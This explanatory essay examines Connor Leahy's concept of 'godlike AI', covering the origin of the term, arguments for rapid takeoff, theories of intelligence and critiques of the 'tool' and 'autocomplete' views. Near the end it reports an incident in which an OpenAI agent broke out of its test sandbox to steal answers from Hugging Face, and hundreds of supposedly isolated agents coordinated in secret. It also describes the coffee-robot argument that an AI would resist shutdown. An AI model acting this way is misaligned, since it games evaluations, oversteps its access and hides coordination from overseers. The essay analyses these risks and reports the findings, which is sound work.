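# Connor Leahy on "godlike AI" and the nature of intelligence

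## What does Connor Leahy mean by "godlike AI"?

"Godlike AI" means artificial intelligence so capable, and so independent of human direction, that humanity could neither resist nor correct it. Connor Leahy, a German-American AI researcher and campaigner, thinks the leading AI companies are on course to build it. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a grassroots group that built some of the first open-source large language models, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT. Two years later he co-founded Conjecture, which London Futurists' *The shocking problem of superintelligence, with Connor Leahy* describes as a for-profit company focused on alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend). Leahy is now US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI worldwide. ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than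 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025.

The term should be compared with two more familiar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do intellectual work across domains at about human level. People disagree about where that level lies. Anthony Aguirre notes in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* that some experts think AGI is decades away while others think it has already arrived. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue in a *Nature* commentary, summarised in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that today's systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, but Leahy applies a stricter test.

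Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans, individually or collectively, in practically all intellectual work. Godlike AI is superintelligence that also has power over the world and the autonomy to use it, so "godlike" describes its standing relative to us. A superintelligence that only answered questions, and that its owners could really switch off, would not be godlike.

### Where the term comes from

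The phrase is usually credited to Ian Hogarth, an investor with stakes in more than 50 AI startups, who used it in a *Financial Times* essay in April 2023. Al-Sibai's *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God* quotes Hogarth's objection to the abbreviation AGI: "A three-letter acronym doesn't capture the enormity of what AGI would represent." Hogarth proposed "God-like AI" instead, defining it as a superintelligent computer that develops on its own, makes sense of its surroundings unsupervised and can transform the world. Hogarth wrote that such a system did not yet exist but could escape human control or understanding, and might make humanity obsolete or destroy it.

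People in Leahy's circle took the word from Hogarth and credited him. In October 2023, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed policies against extinction risk from AI. Andrea Miotti worked at both ControlAI and Conjecture at the time. Miotti and Wasil list several names for AI that surpasses human performance, including "AGI" and "artificial superintelligence", and say that Hogarth "more aptly" called such systems godlike, given the immense capabilities they would have.

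ControlAI started that same month, just before governments met for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The terms it used in public already varied. Its *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that the polling company YouGov asked voters about "superintelligent AI", and 60% thought that public policy should prevent it from emerging.

Leahy's fullest statement came in 2024 in *The Compendium*, a long document he published with Miotti, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi. It was meant to give readers without technical knowledge one connected account of why AGI threatens human extinction, who is racing to build it and what could stop them. They promised to keep revising it. *The Compendium* describes AI reaching first AGI, then superintelligence, and then a level at which it is "a god compared to humans".

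Separating AGI from godlike AI is a change from 2023, and an improvement. Hogarth had offered "God-like AI" as a better name for AGI itself, and Miotti and Wasil conflated the two terms in much the same way. If the terms are interchangeable, anyone who grants that human-level AI is possible seems to have granted that godlike AI is possible too, without any argument for it. Treating them as separate stages means someone has to explain how AGI leads to godlike AI.

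More recently the campaigners have mostly said "superintelligence". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported on a 2025 statement that demands a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. Leahy used the same word on American television in August 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. One plausible reason for the change is that the word "godlike" would probably make it harder to get signatures from people as different as the Pope's AI adviser and Steve Bannon.

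### Is the word religious, or an advertisement?

Critics objected to the vocabulary early on. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023) recommends examining each camp's language for its motives, and attributes the image of a godlike AI to a faction it calls "the Doomsayers". The religious comparison is older than the phrase. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, says the astronomer Martin Rees likened belief in a coming technological "singularity" to belief in the Rapture, when God is supposed to take the faithful to heaven. The history considers Rees's scepticism reasonable for its time, because no formal framework or observations supported the early speculation.

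Leahy and colleagues accept half of that complaint, writing that humanity lacks a formal theory of intelligence. They base their case instead on AI passing human benchmarks at an unprecedented pace. Belief in the Rapture has never had evidence of this kind, but rapid progress so far falls well short of showing that AI will become godlike.

The suspicion that "godlike AI" is salesmanship is weaker, because people seldom advertise a product by asking for it to be slowed or banned. Calling a product godlike does flatter it, and Hogarth had money in the industry, but he wanted the race slowed. Miotti and Wasil asked governments to ban, outside a single international institution, any AI system trained with more than 10^24 computing operations, a cap they put at around the size of ChatGPT.

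The better reason to be wary of the word "godlike" is that it implies unlimited power, while the argument requires only a system that humans cannot stop. Read literally, "a god compared to humans" describes relative power, but readers will take it to mean unlimited power anyway.

### Power without malice

*The Compendium* argues that godlike AI is dangerous because of its power and autonomy, whatever its intentions. This contradicts the common assumption that an AI would have to hate us to be dangerous. *The Compendium* predicts that as AI systems get better at pursuing goals by themselves, those goals will drift from ours, and that by then we will be "powerless to control them". It compares the result to the extinctions humans have caused among other species, mostly without meaning to.

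Hogarth's essay gives a more concrete example, reproduced by Longreads, from a 2021 lecture by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In this hypothetical, the United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic. The UN knows that badly specified goals are risky, so it also requires that by-products be non-toxic and that no fish be harmed. The system devises a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone suffocates.

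The story shows that a disaster doesn't require malice, since the harm comes from a gap in the instructions given to a system that can act on a planetary scale. The same gap in instructions to a weak system would have wasted only an afternoon. The story does much less to show that disaster is likely, because it assumes that a machine clever enough to re-engineer the sea would either fail to notice what its users would have wanted or notice and carry on anyway. Whether real systems would behave this way is a question about alignment that can't be answered by pointing to their power.

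### Why AI would not stop at human level

All of this assumes that AI will far surpass humans. Leahy and colleagues argue that as AI automates more of what people do, the gap between AI and humans shrinks, and that a system able to do everything a human can do on a computer is "functionally" AGI. They also define AGI as intelligence that exceeds that of humans, which is a higher bar, but their argument relies on the lower one. Because people do AI research on computers, an AGI could do the research that produces better AI, and they conclude that it would "quickly scale to superintelligence".

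The word "quickly" needs support. Why should a machine that matches a human researcher amount to more than one extra researcher? The usual answer starts from the ways in which software differs from a brain:

- **Copying.** A human expert takes decades to raise and train. A trained model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows.
- **Speed.** The same model finishes its work sooner on faster chips or with more efficient code. Nobody can do this for a neuron.
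- **Size.** Developers can train a larger model with more computing power, while the human brain has to fit inside a skull.

Each of these turns money and hardware into more thinking. In the last step, AI improves the methods and the chips, and the improved AI then does the next round of research. *The Compendium* estimates that going from a system about as smart as humanity to one beyond every human scientific frontier would take "on the order of weeks or months".

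Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also examine how AI might develop after AGI. In *From AGI to ASI*, they use "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system more capable than large organisations of humans. This threshold is far below "godlike", since governments sometimes break up large organisations. They describe four possible routes, which could run in parallel: scaling up AGI, finding a new paradigm, superintelligence emerging from large collectives of AI agents, and AI recursively improving itself.

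By the group's figures, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. These multiply to 11.25, which the group rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would increase effective compute ten-billion-fold, enough to run more copies than there are people for every AI instance that can run today.

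Even if the investment boom ends, they estimate that improvements in hardware and algorithms alone would make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper each year. At that rate, a job costing $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if AI became no more capable than it is today. Their examples of such jobs include the AI runs that constructed a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

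The loop is harder to quantify. Let A be the capability of AI. If A grows at a constant percentage rate, then dA/dt = kA, and growth is exponential. If better AI also speeds up the research, that rate rises with A. The simplest version is dA/dt = kA², whose solution, A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(kA₀). This is hyperbolic growth, and the point where A becomes infinite is the literal "singularity".

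No physical system reaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions normally bend such a curve into an S long before that, and that nobody knows where this one will bend because the automation of AI research has only just begun. Leahy's argument still holds if the curve flattens at any point far enough above human level.

It fails if obstacles slow progress early, and the DeepMind group names several that might. Returns could diminish, so that exponential growth in compute produces only linear gains. Each more advanced model may need far more computing power, which would cancel out the savings. Work that still requires humans would become the bottleneck for everything else. The current approach might also reach its limits by the end of this decade. The group is less worried about a shortage of good training data, since systems can learn from data that they generate themselves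 through practice. They are certain that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and think it might never cure ageing or restore the climate.

The DeepMind report supports Leahy's argument about where AI is heading much better than his argument about how fast it will get there. *The Compendium* says AGI will scale quickly, while Genewein and colleagues write that continued acceleration over the next years "cannot be ruled out". They suggest that society may face a series of upheavals rather than one great step. This matters to a campaigner because a parliament can, at least in principle, respond to a series of upheavals, but can do very little about a single step that takes a few weeks.

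In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an interviewer asked Leahy how feasible it is to build a system exactly as intelligent as a human and no smarter. Part of the difficulty is that "human level" may not be a single point on a scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper from 2026, examines the assumption that intelligences fall into a single order from subhuman to superhuman, and notes that talk of an exponential "intelligence explosion" depends on it. Without such an order, there is no single quantity that could grow exponentially.

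Real AI systems are uneven, brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, which both supports and weakens Leahy's case. If AGI means doing everything a person can do on a computer, an uneven system qualifies only when its weakest skill reaches human level. By then it will be far better than people at many other tasks, so it would never be at human level across the board. But an uneven system might also improve quickly at mathematics and programming without getting much better at persuasion, or at holding on to power when people try to take it away, and a godlike AI would need those abilities too.

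## What does Leahy think intelligence is?

What intelligence is, and whether its parts occur together, determines whether a system that excels at mathematics and programming would also be good at persuasion or at keeping power. Leahy gave a long answer in *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets*, a January 2023 Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Gus Docker. He drew more on chimpanzees than on computers, and he acknowledged that much of his answer was guesswork.

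### Two definitions of AGI

Leahy told Docker that AGI is "ultimately a marketing term" and that nobody has the one true definition. He used two definitions. Under the weak one, AGI is a system that can learn any task at human level or better with reasonable computing power and effort. Under the strict one, it is AI that "has the thing that humans have that chimps don't".

Leahy thinks GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, arguably met the weak definition. He argued that most office work can be recast as turning one sequence of text into another, and that a large model could learn most of these tasks from labelled examples. Whether this meets the definition depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". A model that needs a hundred thousand labelled examples to learn an office job has done something much less impressive than a new employee who picks it up from a few weeks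 of instruction. Leahy said he used the strict definition because people complained about the weak one.

Leahy illustrates the strict definition with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. By Leahy's account, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued that AGI is a bad concept because no system can do everything. Leahy replied that an AGI needs to be able to invent AlphaFold when it meets the protein-folding problem, but doesn't need to have AlphaFold's skill with proteins already.

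This is a good answer to LeCun. If generality means having every skill on a list, every finite system will lack some of them. Leahy's version requires the ability to develop a missing skill when a problem calls for it, as humans did when they built aircraft despite having no wings. No system could solve every possible problem, but humans can't either, and Leahy's argument only requires AI to have the general ability that humans have.

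But no individual human passes the AlphaFold test. A large team built AlphaFold over several years and trained it on protein structures that other scientists had spent decades working out in laboratories. A machine that did the team's work alone would match a research organisation, which puts strict AGI close to the DeepMind group's threshold for superintelligence. Someone who accepts that weak AGI has arrived therefore concedes very little about strict AGI.

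### What humans have that chimps lack

Leahy thinks a human brain is basically a scaled-up chimp brain. He compares the difference to the one between GPT-3 and its larger successor, GPT-4, and says the human brain "just has more parameters" (parameters are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts). As evidence that evolution selected strongly for brain size, he points out that babies' large heads make human birth unusually dangerous, and that babies are born before their skull bones fuse. Size can't be the whole explanation, because elephants and sperm whales have bigger brains than ours.

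Leahy calls brain size the hardware, but says the real difference between humans and chimps is that humans have memes, in Richard Dawkins's sense of ideas and practices that people copy from one another and that evolve as they spread. Genes change only from one generation to the next, whereas people can try out and discard many ideas within one lifetime. Leahy imagines meeting a Palaeolithic ancestor, whom he would easily beat at writing or abstract reasoning. He could teach the ancestor mathematics, and the ancestor could teach him to hunt, but neither of them could teach a chimp.

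Living in groups multiplies the effect for humans because they learned to cooperate. Leahy describes society as "another hack to increase parameter count", a way to make several brains work somewhat like one. Chimps from different bands fight when they meet, so a large crowd of chimps is less capable than a small one.

He also uses memes to explain a puzzle from the Stone Age. In his telling, anatomically modern humans made hand axes for about 70,000 years and did little else. Then, within roughly 10,000 years, art and new kinds of tools appeared, perhaps first in a single East African tribe, and spread. Skeletons from before and after look the same, so Leahy suspects that ideas changed rather than brains. He calls this a "foom", slang in AI safety for a sudden explosion of intelligence. He describes his explanation as "wild speculation" and warns that one odd rock found in Africa could prove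 it wrong.

Archaeologists have found quite a few such rocks. Earlier human species were making hand axes more than a million years before *Homo sapiens*. The engraved ochre and shell beads from Blombos Cave in South Africa are over 70,000 years old, which makes them older than the supposed burst, usually dated to around 50,000 years ago. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in 2000 that there was no revolution, and that modern behaviour accumulated bit by bit in Africa over a very long time.

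A gradual change fits Leahy's theory of memes well, since culture that builds on itself should develop gradually. But it removes his example of a foom. If human culture took off slowly, the Stone Age is no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI, and the case for one needs other support.

Leahy concludes that AI is the next step, because it is "only memes". Its design is a set of files that can be copied and rewritten, and it can learn from everything humanity has written down, so he expects it to catch up with us quickly. When Docker suggested that AI might not need a society, since no birth canal limits its size, Leahy agreed that it could simply talk to itself. That conclusion is too hasty. Many of the ideas a system gets from reading have survived because people tested them against the world. New ideas about proteins or materials will need testing too, and experiments take time no matter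 how fast the system thinks.

### Why Leahy calls it a folk theory

Leahy said he had a better "folk theory of intelligence" than most people, but it was still a folk theory, by which he meant that it doesn't predict which abilities will appear when. AI developers do have scaling laws, curves that show a language model's average prediction error falling smoothly as the model grows. Leahy thinks these curves reveal little about what a model will be able to do. Particular abilities often stay near zero and then rise steeply, and the smooth curve is the sum of many S-shaped ones. He said no theory specifies that a model will learn a given task at 74.3 billion parameters.

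Some of this suddenness may come from how answers are scored. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of a sum right to receive any credit. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently, its score is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. At 90% per digit the score is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. In this example, steady improvement in the underlying skill looks like a leap. A weaker form of Leahy's complaint still holds, because predicting the score requires predicting how the underlying skill will improve.

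He was equally critical of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. "A benchmark in a vacuum means nothing", he told Docker. A useful one would test a prediction derived from a causal theory of intelligence, so that a bad result could count against the theory. He thought existing benchmarks worked mainly as "coordination technologies", which help people agree that AI has crossed some threshold.

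Leahy's distrust of benchmarks is hard to reconcile with *The Compendium*, which in late 2024 based much of its case on how fast AI was passing human benchmarks. He could repeat his 2023 point that even poor benchmarks are good for persuading people, but poor benchmarks can't also be strong evidence that AI will become godlike. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, have practical reasons for the same distrust. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that developers sometimes train models to the test, and that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. On tasks from Epoch's daily work, such as planning research projects, the best models averaged 65%.

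Leahy says the mathematics doesn't help either, because the standard theories assume a reasoner that stands outside the world it reasons about. One of these theories describes AIXI, a mathematically optimal agent that would need an infinitely large computer. A real reasoner is smaller than the universe, so it can't hold a complete model of it. It is also part of the universe, so a complete model would have to include the reasoner and its model, which would include the reasoner again, and so on without end. Researchers call this the problem of embedded agency.

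An embedded reasoner's achievements also depend on what surrounds it. Leahy gives the example of a fairly dull system with a superintelligent computer to help it. Together they will solve problems far beyond the dull system's own ability, so nobody can predict how well the dull system will do without a model of the computer. This makes it hard to forecast what AI will achieve with access to the internet and other AI systems. Ordinary statistics are still useful, since people reason well about small parts of the world every day.

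Leahy still held this view nearly two years later. The Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024) covers "the need for a science of intelligence" and the point that developers grow modern AI rather than write it. The two are related, because engineers who wrote each ability by hand would know in advance which abilities to expect.

### Measuring optimization power

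One part of this missing science does have a precise form, though it isn't Leahy's. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how strongly a system steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. Take all N possible outcomes and rank them by the system's preferences. Count the number n that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved. Then:

optimization power = log₂(N/n) bits

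A system that achieves an outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 has exerted 10 bits of optimization power, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are good enough, so reaching the best one in a million takes about 20 bits.

The number of bits of optimization depends on the goal. If 30 coin flips all come up heads, that is 30 bits for someone who wanted heads and zero for someone who wanted tails. Someone could cheat by claiming, after any sequence of flips, to have wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore credits a system with a goal only when doing so improves predictions by more bits than it takes to specify the goal. He concedes that nobody can calculate the number for most real problems.

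He also distinguishes optimization power from intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". According to *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, which summarises his next post, one measures intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into building the system.

### Was Stalin a genius?

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) extends this objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He writes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He adds that if intelligence is skill with abstract concepts, it has little to do with power, since "the physicists are not running the world."

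The best reply relies on the division by resources. Stalin got his way through the work of millions of people who obeyed him, and his results look much less impressive once that work is counted as an input. The phrase "many domains" also matters. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose definition *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes, write of achieving goals "in a wide range of environments". Stalin did well in the Soviet Communist Party, but he probably wouldn't have done as well in a physics laboratory.

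Separating intelligence from power preserves the definition but makes Leahy's argument harder, because a very intelligent AI isn't automatically powerful and somebody has to explain where it would get its resources. Patel thinks human power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make others collaborate, and that training AI on valuable tasks such as coding does little to provide either.

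Leahy could defend his view with his own historical example. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Intelligence benefited the group even when it did nothing for the individual. A reader replying to Patel observes that thousands of near-identical AI copies with shared goals could form such a group by themselves. Leahy's account of memes supports a similar conclusion, since he credits human success to what people can do together. Patel does expect automated firms to outcompete everyone else, though by ordinary capitalist means.

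### Does intelligence lie on one scale?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to the definition Patel attacks. But there are a huge number of goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible one would give it a very different score. They also doubt that AI will beat us at virtually everything while its architecture differs so much from ours.

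Leahy can accept nearly all of this. He told Docker that chimps are "absurdly better" than humans at short-term memory and can memorise a string of digits that appears for only a second. That doesn't make chimps and humans evenly matched. To be dangerous, an AI would only have to outperform people at the abilities that decide who is in control, and it could have blind spots everywhere else.

He can't assume that "more intelligent" settles which abilities those are. Humans evolved planning, language and a feel for other people together, but AI training might not produce them together. This objection is more serious than Patel's because better definitions won't remove it; only evidence about how AI abilities develop together could.

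### How close is AI to inventing an AlphaFold?

In 2023 Leahy guessed that strict AGI was two to five insights away, each about as hard as inventing the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. In what he called a "joke timeline", he gave a 30% chance of AGI within four or five years, most of which have now passed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how much the company's agents speed up its AI research. In October, the agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may reflect better choices about what to delegate. The results are also very uneven. The agents failed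 75% of the complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

These figures don't measure performance on the AlphaFold test, because a researcher had already chosen each task. The interviews in OpenAI's study come closer to doing so. Researchers complained about the agents' judgement, and they credited humans with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra that came up in the interviews. They said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

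Epoch AI has tried to test invention directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. That technique trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of its performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

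Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese repost of a *Nature* news story, describes a similar result that a group including Sayash Kapoor at Princeton got with a different method. The group gave an AI system the research questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, but it settled on hypotheses too early and didn't go back when a method failed. The papers' original authors scored its work two out of six and one out of six. The system ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken.

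AI can originate some new things. The Navier–Stokes proof was new, and in October OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results from an internal model. Protein folding resembles a mathematical problem in that scientists can score a predicted shape against the real one. An AI might therefore invent something like AlphaFold well before it can decide which scientific problems are worth working on. But Owen and Bye's task also had a clear score, and the models still fell far short.

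Public evidence indicates that AI has met the weak definition, or nearly has, but not the strict one. The researchers don't expect this gap to be permanent. In the interviews, one OpenAI researcher expressed "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

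## Why does Leahy reject "just a tool" and "just autocomplete"?

Many people accept that AI is improving quickly but don't expect it to become godlike. Some hold the autocomplete view, that language models only predict likely next words and therefore do not reason or understand. Others hold the tool view, that AI, however capable, remains an instrument whose effects depend on the people who use it. Refuting one view does not refute the other, because a machine that reasons could still be a tool, and a computer worm can spread out of control without understanding anything.

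### What next-word prediction involves

A language model starts out as a huge collection of random numbers. During training it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Real models use fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) The training program then adjusts the numbers so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. The usual penalty for each guess is:

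penalty = −log₂(p) bits

Here p is the probability the model gave to the right word. The penalty is one bit if the model gave that word 50%, and about 6.6 bits if it gave it 1%. The trained model writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and predicting again. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, the philosopher David Chalmers observed that GPT-3 contained no major new technology and was basically a much larger GPT-2, but he still considered it one of the most important AI systems anyone had built.

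*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, is the best-known statement of the autocomplete view. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how often those forms occur together, with no reference to meaning. They argue that text contains only the form of language, while meaning connects words to the world and to what speakers intend, so a system trained only on text has no access to meaning.

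Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated this in 2020 with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it can't give a useful answer.

Some failures of real models fit this view. *Stochastic parrot*, an encyclopaedia entry on the debate, gives an example in which "newspaper" means a wet object that fell off a table in one sentence and an institution in the next. Some models agreed that the phrase for one could replace the phrase for the other.

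Cruder versions of the view are easier to dismiss. *Against LLM reductionism* lists several, including the idea that a model just retrieves its answers from a massive look-up table. Even if only ten words were plausible at each point in a text, there would be 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty words, or more than 500 million for each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. A model that can handle sentences it has never seen must have found regularities in language, even if it lacks much else.

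### Does predicting words limit what a model can learn?

Leahy argues that a training objective doesn't limit what a system can learn in order to meet it. Natural selection rewards only reproduction, yet it produced humans, who can do mathematics. He told Clearer Thinking that it had been clear to him since GPT-2 that language models can do "general purpose reasoning", depending on how people prompt them.

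His point that most office work amounts to turning one sequence into another shows how this could happen. Take a clerk who checks expenses. The company pays up to £150 a night for hotels, and an employee claims £510 for three nights. The claim and the rule are the input sequence, and the right output is "Approve £450, refuse £60."

Suppose a model trains on thousands of these decisions. If it has learned only that refused amounts are multiples of £10 up to £500, it gives each of the 50 candidates a 2% probability, for a loss of 5.6 bits. A model that multiplies and subtracts can give the right figure a 99% probability, for a loss of about 0.01 bits. Training pushes the model towards arithmetic, though nobody told it to do any, because arithmetic predicts the next word better than guessing does.

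Training also pushes the model towards shortcuts. If every claim in the data covered three nights, subtracting £450 would work just as well, and the model would get the first four-night claim wrong. Leahy's argument therefore shows only that learning by prediction doesn't itself limit how capable a model can become. How capable a particular model becomes also depends on its data and size.

Models are also no longer trained only by prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026) summarises an August interview in which Leahy compared this to conditioning a dog. Rewarding correct answers can push a model beyond the writers it imitates, which imitation alone does little to achieve.

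### What the Riemann proof settles

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Mathematicians had been unable to prove the hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, so Claude had no proof to copy. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

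This refutes the claim that systems trained to predict text can't do original reasoning. It doesn't show that prediction alone would have been enough, because Claude's training also rewards success at tasks. Claude also didn't work alone. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

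Bender's argument about meaning holds up better than one might expect, because a formal proof is pure form and a computer can check it without any idea of what a prime number is. The octopus in Bender's thought experiment might conceivably prove theorems and still be unable to help someone fend off a bear. So it remains open whether Claude understands what it proved, and the proof is not evidence either way about whether Claude is conscious. Leahy's argument requires neither understanding nor consciousness, because it is about what AI can do. Chess programs beat grandmasters without, as far as anyone can tell, understanding that they are playing a game.

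A sceptic can also give up the autocomplete view and still doubt that superintelligence is coming. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough and that many key innovations are missing. He wrote this two months before the Riemann proof. The proof doesn't refute him, since a system can prove a great theorem without surpassing people at everything else. But his estimate of how far off superintelligence is looks less secure now that OpenAI's researchers credit AI with helping to generate some of their key insights.

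### The case for calling AI a tool

Someone can see AI as a tool and still think it is dangerous. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about some people using it to oppress and kill others.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the view most fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and mean this as a description of AI today, a prediction and a recommendation. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They think keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs, and that drastic policies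 would do real damage if AI turned out to be normal.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes its thesis as a very weak claim, that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. But Leahy disputes that people can control AI by familiar means. *AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from expecting AI's effects to arrive gradually to treating AI as continuous with earlier technologies. Spreading gradually doesn't make something a tool, since an invasive species can also spread gradually.

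### "Grown, not written"

Leahy's first argument against the tool view is that neural networks are "grown". A programmer who writes ordinary software specifies what it does and can look for the faulty line when it misbehaves. With a neural network, developers choose the data and write the training program, but that program sets the billions of numbers that produce the behaviour, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do. The word comes from his 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute, and The Peter McCormack Show's *AI is MUTATING* (2026) repeats the claim.

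Leahy told Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, that people have "no idea" how these systems work. When Greenberg suggested this was an exaggeration, Leahy revised it to "basically no idea". According to Ashby's summary, Leahy cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that we understand maybe 3% of what happens inside the systems, though it is unclear what the 3% is a share of.

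This argument isn't enough by itself. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain why it worked. People can use something they don't understand if it behaves consistently, because they can learn how it behaves by trial and error. This becomes a problem when a system encounters situations in which nobody has tried it, or when the first error does great harm.

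His second argument is that an agent, unlike a hammer, chooses its own steps toward the goal its user gives it. The example he described to Greenberg was AutoGPT, an early agent from 2023 that needed only a simple loop around a text predictor, GPT-4. The program prompted GPT-4 for a plan, carried out the first step (a web search, say), added the result to the prompt and requested the next step. When Leahy asked for an impressive piece of science, it looked for promising fields, chose cancer research and began reading about a class of compounds. By default it required his approval for each command, but it could also run without it.

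To show why this matters, Leahy imagines a robot that has to fetch coffee as fast as possible. If its owner presses the off button, there will be no coffee, so a robot that ranks actions only by whether coffee arrives will stop the owner from pressing it, even if it has no will to live. This conclusion depends heavily on the robot having no other criterion, since a robot that also gave enough weight to being told to stop would stop.

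Greenberg asked whether a clever system would know what its owner meant. Leahy replied that the problem is whether it cares. He said ChatGPT could explain its makers' intentions quite well and still ignore them when a user found the right trick prompt. This fairly described the chatbots of 2023, but it shows that their good behaviour was fragile, not that they had goals of their own.

### The adversary claim and the Hugging Face incident

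By August 2026 Leahy was putting the point more strongly. Ashby quotes him as saying that "superintelligence is not a weapon or tool - it's an adversary", and that any nation that builds it will be destroyed, no matter who builds it first. This contradicts the usual argument for racing to build it, which assumes that the winner would control a powerful weapon.

Nobody has built superintelligence, so Leahy has to argue from weaker systems. He cites an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. In Ashby's summary, an AI struggling with a test concluded that it would be easier to steal the answers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It broke out of its isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, a job that would normally take elite government hackers days, weeks or months. OpenAI later discovered that many agents had been coordinating on a message board.

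METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as Ashby's summary, so Leahy had presumably not read it. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They confirmed that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

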